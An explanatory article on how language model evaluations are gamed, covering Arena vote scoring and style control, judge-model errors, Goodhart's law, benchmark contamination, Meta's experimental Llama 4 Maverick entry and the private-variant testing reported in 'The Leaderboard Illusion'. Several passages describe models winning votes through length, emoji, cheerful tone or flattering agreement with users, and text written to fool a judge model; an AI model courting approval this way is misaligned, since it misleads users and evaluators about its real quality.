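# How language model evaluations are gamed: Arena leaderboards, judge models and benchmark contamination

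## How language models are scored, and what it means to game a score

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write text by training on large amounts of it. Developers, customers and researchers compare them by scores. Companies usually publish a new model's results on standard tests, and public leaderboards rank hundreds of models. The scores come from three kinds of evaluation. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions and checks the answers against a key. On the Arena, a public website, visitors vote for one of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A judge model is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers.

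Every such score is a proxy for something people care about but cannot measure directly, such as how useful a model is or how well it reasons. Gaming a score means raising it without a matching improvement in that quality. A developer can do this unintentionally and never find out.

### One answer, three verdicts

A school arithmetic problem can show how the three kinds of evaluation differ. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report two chatbots' answers to it. The problem is to find the total price of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and the other $295.

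On a fixed benchmark, a program compares each chatbot's number with the answer key and gives both chatbots zero, with no credit for coming close. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right, and anyone who reruns the test under the same conditions should get roughly the same score.

Suppose a visitor to the Arena types in the same problem. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation and then votes by pressing a button, which can favour A, favour B, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal the models' names. One prompt, two anonymous answers and a vote make up a battle. The site doesn't indicate that the correct total is $280. A visitor who does the sum will probably press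 "both are bad", but one who doesn't may pick $295 because it looks more plausible, or whichever answer has the nicer explanation, and the vote counts the same.

Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and finish by naming a winner or a tie. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but gave their sum as $295, and it chose the chatbot that had also answered $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem on its own, it correctly answered $280. They concluded that the chatbots' answers had misled it.

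In 20 trials judging answers to ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced that to 6. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and pasted its solution into the judging prompt as a reference, which reduced the failures to 3.

The same judge, GPT-4, did much better on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Zheng and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. So GPT-4 matched a typical human about as well as another human would, which is a good result for a cheap substitute. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, however, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

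### Why votes and judges appeared in 2023

LMSYS, a research group based largely at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in the spring of 2023, when new chatbots were coming out every week. (It later became LMArena, and in 2026 simply Arena.) According to the post announcing it, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the main reason for building it was that people ask chatbots open-ended questions, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. Unlike a sum, a travel blog post about Hawaii has many good versions, so older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are little use for grading it.

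Fixed tests also missed improvements that users noticed at once. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with two related models. LLaMA-13B was a base model from Meta, trained to continue text but not to converse. Vicuna-13B was the same model after further training on users' chats. Asked how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA gave three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna gave three examples and explained them. Their scores were close on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at 47.0 for LLaMA and 52.1 for Vicuna. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, LLaMA scored 2.61 and Vicuna 6.39.

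In the Federal Reserve example, though, GPT-4 called Vicuna's answer accurate even though the answer's first point was that bond purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans. They usually lower those rates, because buying bonds raises their price and lowers their yield.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main technical paper on the site, argues for a live test because fixed tests have two further problems. Once a test is on the web, its questions, answers or close paraphrases can end up in the next model's training text, which researchers call contamination. Tests also saturate, which means that most strong models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. Having the public type in new questions every day gives some protection against both problems.

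But votes take time to gather, and expert raters cost money. Judge models could approximate human preferences in minutes. By June 2023, the LMSYS leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) showed all three kinds of evaluation: a rating from 42,000 Arena votes, a GPT-4 grade on MT-Bench, and an MMLU score.

### From votes to an Arena score

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. If the site simply counted wins, a model that happened to meet weak opponents would come out too high. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into a scale. It assigns each competitor a single strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other:

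P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' Arena scores. Chiang and colleagues write the same relation with e in place of 10 and without the 400. Multiplying the model strengths in their version by about 174 and adding a constant produces four-digit numbers that look like chess players' Elo ratings. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would not change them.

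If one model leads another by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64% of battles. A lead of 11 points gives 51.6%, or roughly three more wins than losses in every hundred battles. Leads also add up. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A is 200 above C, and the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

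The gaps at the top have shrunk. In December 2023 GPT-4-Turbo scored 1217 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 1112, so GPT-4-Turbo should have won about 65% of their battles. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026, with 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520. With a seven-point lead, Carbon should win 51% of their battles. Even against the tenth-place model, which scored 1501, Carbon should win only about 54%.

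The Arena computes the scores by finding the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The Arena originally used the standard Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post, LMSYS explained that most language models stay the same from one battle to the next and that the site holds the full record of votes, so the order of battles did not need to affect the scores. The Bradley–Terry model is also easy to extend, and Arena now uses an extended version for style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of an answer's length and formatting.

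The method rests on assumptions, and several of the later disputes are about whether they hold.

**Representative sampling.** The battles behind a model's score have to be a fair sample of the battles it could have fought. Chiang and colleagues partly correct for uneven sampling by giving less weight to pairings that the site shows often. But weighting can't recover discarded results, which is why Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, object to developers testing unreleased variants on the site and publishing only the best one. Uneven numbers of battles may matter too. A study described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and warned that a newcomer could otherwise look stronger than it is.

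The formula assigns each model a single fixed strength, so it cannot represent a model that changes over time, or one that beats B but loses to C when B usually beats C. LMSYS ran into the first problem early on, when it pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. More often, the problem is that models are good at different things. If a model excels in Korean but struggles with code, its score depends on how many visitors write in Korean. Chiang and colleagues point out that the usual margins of error can still be valid when the single-strength assumption fails, given the right correction. The margins then apply to the best single score for that particular mix of prompts and opponents.

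To compare all the models' scores, every model has to be linked to every other by some chain of battles. If one group of models has only fought among itself, raising all their scores by 100 points would fit the votes equally well, so the votes can't be used to rank the group above or below the rest. In practice the network of battles rarely splits completely, but retiring older models can leave few battles connecting some models to the rest.

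### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a score's accuracy when somebody tries to raise the score, a case not covered so far. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

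This slogan is too general to settle much, because measures fail in different ways. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four of these ways in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which they wrote with AI safety, economics and public policy in mind. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which criticizes how companies and researchers rely on metrics, uses the same four.

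A measured score is the true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a favourable error. This is the *regressional* effect. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the Arena and got scores of 1069 and 1052. Reporting only the higher score would have given the model 17 more points than the lower one, purely by chance.

If the true strengths of a developer's candidates and the errors in measuring them follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate that measures 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points better than average. The top scorer is still the most likely to be the best, but its score is too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

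That reassurance depends on the errors staying modest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scorers. A loophole in a test plausibly acts like this sort of error, because most answers don't use it, and those that do gain more from it than they would from any honest improvement.

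*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. GPT-4's 85% agreement with human raters was measured on answers that chatbots wrote to answer the question. The figure doesn't measure agreement on text written purely to get a high score from the judge, and researchers later found such text. Unlike regressional failure, extremal failure gives little warning, because all the earlier measurements looked fine.

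Gaming is *causal* when it raises something that correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality. But a model pushed to write longer answers does so without adding information. The correlation then fails even at ordinary lengths, because length never made the answers good. Contamination is also causal, since a model that has seen the test questions scores higher without becoming more capable.

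In the *adversarial* case, another party with its own goals acts on the measure. For example, a voter might recognise which anonymous answer comes from a favourite company and vote for it whatever it says. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues note in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that leaderboard positions now affect publicity, funding and revenue, so there is a reason to game them. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to the (possibly legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

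The four mechanisms often occur together. A developer who tunes a model for Arena votes may lengthen its answers, pick the luckiest of several candidates, and end up with a style far from anything the voters had seen. It still helps to ask which mechanism contributed most, because collecting more votes reduces a regressional error but not a causal one.

### Cheating, selection and invalid measurement

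Arguments about gamed evaluations tend to slide between three complaints that need quite different evidence.

Deliberate cheating means breaking the rules of a test, or misleading people about what was tested, to get a better score. Training a model on questions known to be in the test would count, as would organizing votes for one's own product. A suspiciously high score can prompt an accusation of cheating, but proving it requires knowing what the rules were and what the people involved knew.

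Selection inflates scores without any of this, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. A developer who tries several versions and releases the top scorer may think of it as ordinary product testing, and in most respects it is. Selection also happens across a whole leaderboard. With hundreds of models listed, the one in first place has on average had some luck, even if every developer entered a single model and behaved perfectly. If selection inflated a model's score, the score will tend to drop when the model is measured again on fresh votes or questions.

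An invalid measurement passes that check, because the score comes out the same every time but still reflects something other than what people take it to mean. For example, when Zheng and colleagues gave a small model, LLaMA-7B, further training on 3,000 well-chosen conversations, its MT-Bench grade rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Nobody cheated, and luck had little to do with it. Zheng and colleagues' explanation was that a small amount of good conversation can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 grades highly, without teaching it much else.

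Whether that rise is a fault depends on what someone claims it shows. The grade is decent evidence that people will find the model pleasanter to talk to, but poor evidence that it knows more or reasons better, and a thousand more judgments from GPT-4 would not change that. The same is true of Arena votes, which measure fairly directly what visitors prefer. Much of the trouble starts when press releases describe the preferred model as smarter.

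Contamination makes it easy to confuse two complaints, that a score is invalid and that a company cheated. A company may have trained a model on a benchmark's questions on purpose, or its software may have collected them along with the rest of the web. Either way, the test now partly measures memory, so the score is invalid as evidence of reasoning even if the company acted in good faith. An outsider can't tell from the score alone which of the two happened, and showing that the score is inflated doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

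## Llama 4 Maverick: a chat version tuned to win votes

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, announced them in a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. Al-Dahle listed an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" among Maverick's selling points. That score put Maverick second on the Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

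The word "experimental" was easy to miss. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first reported that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction saying that the score belonged to a different model from the one Meta had released. Other people noticed the difference because the Maverick available elsewhere behaved nothing like the one on the Arena, even with Meta's recommended setup. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the results "fake", although the votes themselves were real.

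Meta said that it had optimized the Arena version "for conversationality", AiNews reported, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company often explores several variants of a model. (Singh and colleagues later counted 27 that Meta had tested privately on the Arena before this release.)

The Arena responded on 8 April with a statement, which Willison also copied. It said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. The Arena promised to update its policies, which suggests that the old ones left some room for interpretation. It also released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable Maverick to the site.

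By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. The Decoder cautions that the scores of neighbouring models often differed very little, so the fall of thirty places may make the gap in scores look larger than it was. The older Qwen 2.5 also ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time, so a low rank was not very good evidence of a weak model.

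### Three accusations against Meta

Critics accused Meta of three different things, and the evidence for them is far from equal.

Meta entered one model on the Arena and released another, which nobody disputes. Al-Dahle mentioned this in the announcement, and the entry's full name was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. People disagree about whether that was enough disclosure. A reader could easily take "experimental chat version" to mean an early build of the same product, and wouldn't learn from the phrase that Meta had tuned the model to please the people whose votes produced the score.

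Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, made a broader accusation in January 2026, when he told the Financial Times that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 in maths and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 and 80. A table that reports 80 for both describes a model that doesn't exist. Meta did something similar when it advertised the Arena score alongside Maverick's results on other benchmarks, though it labelled the Arena score as coming from a different version. LeCun's remark suggests that the practice went further. He was a senior insider, but Al-Dahle headed the generative AI group.

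Neither practice requires a model to have seen any test questions. The accusation that Meta trained Llama 4 on test sets is separate and more serious, and Al-Dahle denied it: "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He said users were reporting uneven quality because the companies hosting the models needed several days to get their software working properly.

This explanation may account for some of the poor results, but it can't account for the gap between the Arena version and the released one, because those were different models. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs standard tests on new models, at first gave Scout 36 points on its combined index. It then began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and Scout's score rose to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

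Maverick did badly on a test of understanding long stories, scoring 28.1% at a length of 120,000 tokens (word fragments) against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that had memorized the standard tests might well score this badly on a different one, but so might a model that was just poor at long texts. None of this is evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

### What the voters were choosing

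The released battles suggest why the experimental version did so well. The Decoder found that its answers were consistently longer than its opponents' and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In an example from Surge AI, someone asked the model what time it was. The reply didn't answer the question, but had several bullet points, bold text and emoji.

Such examples show the model's style, but not how many votes that style won. The experimental version may also have given better answers. Voters do sometimes choose an answer that is plainly wrong. In another of Surge AI's examples, they chose one that treated a round 9-inch cake pan as the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

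Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had been a choice between A and B, picking at random would have produced disagreement about 50% of the time. Surge AI's result is hard to reconcile with that of Zheng and colleagues, whose human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time even with ties included. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free ones.

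Wu and Aji provide better evidence in *Style Over Substance* because they put the errors into the answers themselves and so knew where each error was. They asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare the answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

### How style control works

The Arena already had a method for estimating how much a model's style contributes to its score. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024), the site's developers asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. They suspected that length and formatting were responsible, and added both to the score calculation.

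The Bradley–Terry calculation is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. Without style control, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two models' strengths, β_A − β_B. Style control adds four terms:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The four z's measure how the two answers in a battle differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. The γ's are the weights of those differences, the same for every model. A computer finds the β's and γ's that together best fit all the votes.

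For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 20/1020, or about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 20/60, or about 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second. LMSYS then normalized these values so that the four weights could be compared.

The regression can separate style from strength because a model's answers vary in style from one battle to the next. If a model beats the same opponents more often when its answer is the longer one, the weight for length is positive. That weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

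If normalizing has its usual meaning here, a length difference of one standard deviation adds 0.249 to the sum inside the sigmoid. Between two equally strong models, that gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, the same as a lead of 43 Arena points. If two models split their battles evenly but one always writes answers that much longer, the wordier model's β must be 0.249 lower for the formula to give 50%. Under style control, it therefore scores 43 points below the other model.

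The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate because long answers usually contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

The ranks of some models changed a lot. Several models share a rank below because their scores were too close to separate.

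| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had by far the largest weight, but Claude 3 Opus gained more from the correction for formatting than from the one for length. A model's adjustment depends on how much voters like a feature and how far the model's use of it differs from its rivals'. Opus presumably used much less formatting than the models ranked near it. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first under every version of the correction, so its lead didn't depend on the four features.

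Style control was an optional view at first. It had evidently become the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an exception for the leaderboard of models that search the web. That leaderboard would go back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes differently there.

### What style control leaves in

The Decoder reported that the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control on. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of the model's success. The rest came either from better answers or from kinds of appeal that the four terms don't measure.

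Tone is one possible reason the experimental Maverick won votes. Two weeks after Arena's statement on Maverick, the site published *Sentiment Control*, which added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With the new terms, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

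Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is what a 100-point lead would produce. Cheerfulness may not explain all of this, because 64% is a raw win rate and the more cheerful models may also have been better. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena suggests is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them.

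A tone label will catch gushing praise but miss a calm answer that flatters a user by agreeing with their mistaken opinion. None of these terms depends on whether an answer is true. If the answer about the cake pans had been short, plain and unenthusiastic, its win would have raised the model's score as much as a correct answer's win.

Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. A longer answer sometimes wins because it is better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the model works through the steps, which makes the answer longer and also more likely to be right. The regression includes length but not correctness, so it attributes votes won by the reasoning to length, and then lowers the score of every model that tends to write long answers. The length correction that researchers apply to judge models has the same problem.

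More votes would not solve this, because in every battle the models determined the length of their own answers. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. If researchers varied the length of an answer while keeping its content the same, they could measure how much voters care about length itself.

### Checking the facts instead

Arena has continued to add terms to the regression. In May 2026, according to its changelog, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and answers from the company whose model they had been chatting with, so Arena added a term for each bias.

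In the summer of 2026, Arena tried a different approach to answers that are confident but wrong. It now takes a random sample of battles and extracts the factual claims from both answers, keeping only those that someone could check on the web. AI agents with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates their estimates against a set of verified examples. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then finds the scores that best fit both the votes, weighted at 75%, and the factual comparisons, weighted at 25%.

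Arena has checked over two million claims this way. About 87% of those from its ordinary text battles were true. Across models, factual accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation, so a model's popularity is only weak evidence that it gets its facts right. Most of the top models lose points as the weight on facts increases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 lose the most, while OpenAI's models mostly hold steady or gain.

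The factual comparison has its own bias, towards answers that make few claims. An answer with ten claims, nine of them true, loses to an answer with a single true claim. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it loses if they are false on the whole and only ties if they are true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the easiest way to avoid false statements is to make no claims, and Arena relies on the votes to penalize models that do this. Opinions don't count as checkable claims, so a model can tell users that they have asked a brilliant question without hurting its factual ranking. In July 2026 the factual ranking was still optional, and visitors had to turn it on in the leaderboard's filters.

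## The Leaderboard Illusion: private testing of model variants on the Arena

Meta could enter a special version of Maverick because the Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues published "The Leaderboard Illusion", a study of how developers were using this arrangement. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it the same year. The study alleges that a few companies tested many private variants and published only the score they liked best. It also alleges that the site showed those companies' models more often than other developers' models, so they collected far more of the users' prompts, which they could train on. According to the study, the site had also stopped showing most of its older models, usually without announcing it.

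Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models and enters them on the Arena, so they had a stake in the outcome. The other institutions included Princeton and MIT, according to The Decoder. The Cohere researchers also had evidence that outsiders lacked. Singh and colleagues explain in their conference slides that they learned about private testing and noticed the uneven sampling while submitting their own models. Cohere also had a record of the prompts the Arena had sent to its models.

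### How the researchers counted private variants

The study covers about two million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from votes and leaderboard snapshots that the Arena had published or shared with Cohere. These records leave out private variants, so the researchers wrote a program that started 5,864 battles on the Arena from January to March 2025, about 150 a day. The program asked both models "Who are you?", and the answers usually revealed the developer. This also kept the program from affecting the leaderboard, because the Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity.

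The researchers identified 64 private models this way. Meta had 27, plus another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10, Amazon had 7, Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none.

Asking a chatbot who made it is unreliable. Some experimental systems built by the Arena's own team claimed to be ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Two of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, labelled unicorn-engine-4 and unicorn-engine-7, were each identified from a single reply. But most of the others named Meta or its Llama models many times, and the one labelled kronus did so 73 times. The program also collected only a small sample of battles, and 14 more private models never gave a usable answer, so the totals are probably too low. Meta may have had the most variants partly because it was about to release Llama 4.

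In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators did not dispute the figure of 27. Willison, who follows the field closely, knew that developers previewed models on the Arena and that visitors enjoyed this, but the scale of the testing surprised him.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

How much a developer gains by keeping the best of several scores depends on how many variants it tests and how widely their scores vary. Let F(x) be the chance that a single variant scores at most x. If the scores are independent, the chance that all N variants score at most x is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the best of N scores is more likely than a single score to exceed any given level. The expected gain from keeping the best score is the area between the two curves:

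expected gain = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain is the curve's standard deviation times a factor that depends only on the number of variants. The factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, and going from ten to fifty adds less than going from one to ten.

However, the variants a developer tests are seldom identical. They may differ in training data or settings, and voters may really prefer some of them. Suppose a developer tests ten variants whose true Arena strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the error in measuring each one has a standard deviation of 10. The variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a variance of 400 + 100 = 500 and a standard deviation of about 22.4. Multiplying by 1.54 gives an expected best score 34.4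 points above the average variant.

True differences account for 400/500, or 80%, of the variance, so on average they account for 80% of the winner's lead. The lead then consists of 27.5 points of real preference among Arena voters and 6.9 points of luck. If the Arena tested the winner again using only new votes, the winner's score would drop by about 6.9 points on average, with no further drop expected in later tests.

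Singh and colleagues treat all 34.4 points as bias, and point out that the larger part, 27.5 points, remains however many votes the site collects. Calling that part bias is misleading if the score is meant to describe the released model, because Arena voters do prefer the winning variant to the average one by that much.

The complaint is fair if people use the leaderboard to compare developers. Suppose developer A's variants average 1200 and developer B's average 1215. If A picks the best of ten and B enters one at random, A's model will have an expected true strength of about 1227 and rank above B's. That ranking would correctly show which of the two released models voters prefer, but with the same ten attempts, B could have released a model at about 1242. A difference of this size matters near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close.

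The variant with the highest Arena score may also be little better than the other candidates in other respects. In the example, its true Arena strength is on average 1.38 standard deviations above theirs. If another ability, such as accuracy on medical questions, has a correlation of 0.3 with Arena strength among the candidates, the winner will on average be only 0.41 standard deviations better at it, and if there is no correlation, it will be no better.

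### Eleven points, fifty or a hundred

How much the developers gained from private testing depends on how much their variants differed. Nobody outside the companies knows this because the Arena never published the private scores, so each side in the dispute relied on a simulation.

The summary of findings in the study's May 2025 text puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text and appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. These can't both be right, because testing more variants cannot reduce the expected gain. If the measured scores follow a bell curve, gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. Gaining 100 from 10 requires 65, which would mean that two variants of the same model typically differed by more than 70 points. The smaller figure is more believable, and the larger one may be left over from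 an earlier draft. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the NeurIPS version or in the slides.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argued that even this would disappear as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve without using the Bradley–Terry model, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for the curve. The May text describes a new simulation that uses individual battles and Bradley–Terry scores. This addresses the missing model, but the researchers still had to choose how much the variants differed.

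But the note's own simulation used identical submissions, which amounts to choosing a difference of zero, so it measures only luck. The two sides hardly disagree about the gain from luck. For a model in evenly matched battles, the standard error of its Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants should score about 2.25 standard errors above their true level, a gain of about 14 points. The study's appendix gives 17.7 because it uses an approximation, √(2 ln N), that overestimates the gain when the number of variants, N, is small. The estimates for identical variants are therefore 11, 14 and 18 points, and the gap between 11 and 50 comes almost entirely from whether the variants differ.

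The variants surely do differ, since a developer would have little reason to test 27 copies of the same model. LMArena replied that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, which is reasonable, and that any gain beyond luck "has to come from substantial model improvements". The latter claim isn't quite right, because a developer could gain without improving anything. It may have had ten finished candidates of similar quality and used the votes to learn which one the Arena's visitors preferred.

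New votes remove the inflation from luck only if there are enough of them or the site drops the old ones. In the example above, a measurement error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. If the site combined those with 2,000 votes cast after the release, the expected inflation would fall from 6.9 points to about 2.6.

### Two real tests

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that processes images, without telling the Arena that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

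LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise and complained that the researchers had left out the error ranges. The May text includes them, at roughly 21 points either way for each copy. If these are the usual 95% ranges, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. LMArena was right that the result is unremarkable, but this doesn't undermine the researchers' point that noise alone can move a model several places.

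The other test is more realistic. The researchers submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists by Cohere's internal measures and each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The error ranges, about ±27 and ±20 points, again overlap slightly, but that doesn't show the versions are equally strong. Two equally strong models would score 38 or more points apart only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably preferred one version, although a single pair can't show how much variants usually differ. A 38-point gap would be unsurprising if the true spread were 20 points, as in the worked example.

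Cohere had considered both versions good enough to release. An Arena score would have given it a reason, unrelated to its own tests, to choose one of them.

### Was private testing open to everyone?

On its page about the study, Cohere describes an "unstated policy" that let select developers test many models at once. LMArena answered that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said that large labs submit more because they build more models, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

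That comparison is less informative than it seems. "The Leaderboard Illusion" identified six private Cohere models and reports that those on the main leaderboard were part of the researchers' own experiments. It says Cohere had never tested a private variant there before. Cohere's history is therefore some evidence that an established developer could use the Arena for months without testing private variants.

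Both sides are partly right about the policy. LMArena had told the public that developers could test an unreleased model anonymously. But in its reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that all developers could test multiple variants, so the earlier rules evidently hadn't said this. A developer could have read them without realizing that a rival might test 27 variants before a release. The evidence shows that companies that knew what to ask for had an advantage, but not that the Arena turned anyone away.

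### Which models visitors see

"The Leaderboard Illusion" bases its charge of unequal sampling on the highest share of a day's battles in which any one of a developer's models appeared. In the paper's sample, that share was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

These maximums exaggerate the differences, for the same reason that the best of several Arena scores is too high. Google had about 25 models, including private ones, on the site during those months, so it had many more chances than Reka to have an unusually busy day. The daily samples were also small. OpenAI's figure comes from GPT-4.5, which appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the program started on 28 February 2025, when the model was new.

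Even so, a tenfold difference is too large to be sampling error. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That may explain how often GPT-4.5 appeared. It less clearly explains why Google's "enigma", an unreleased variant that visitors could not use anywhere else, appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January.

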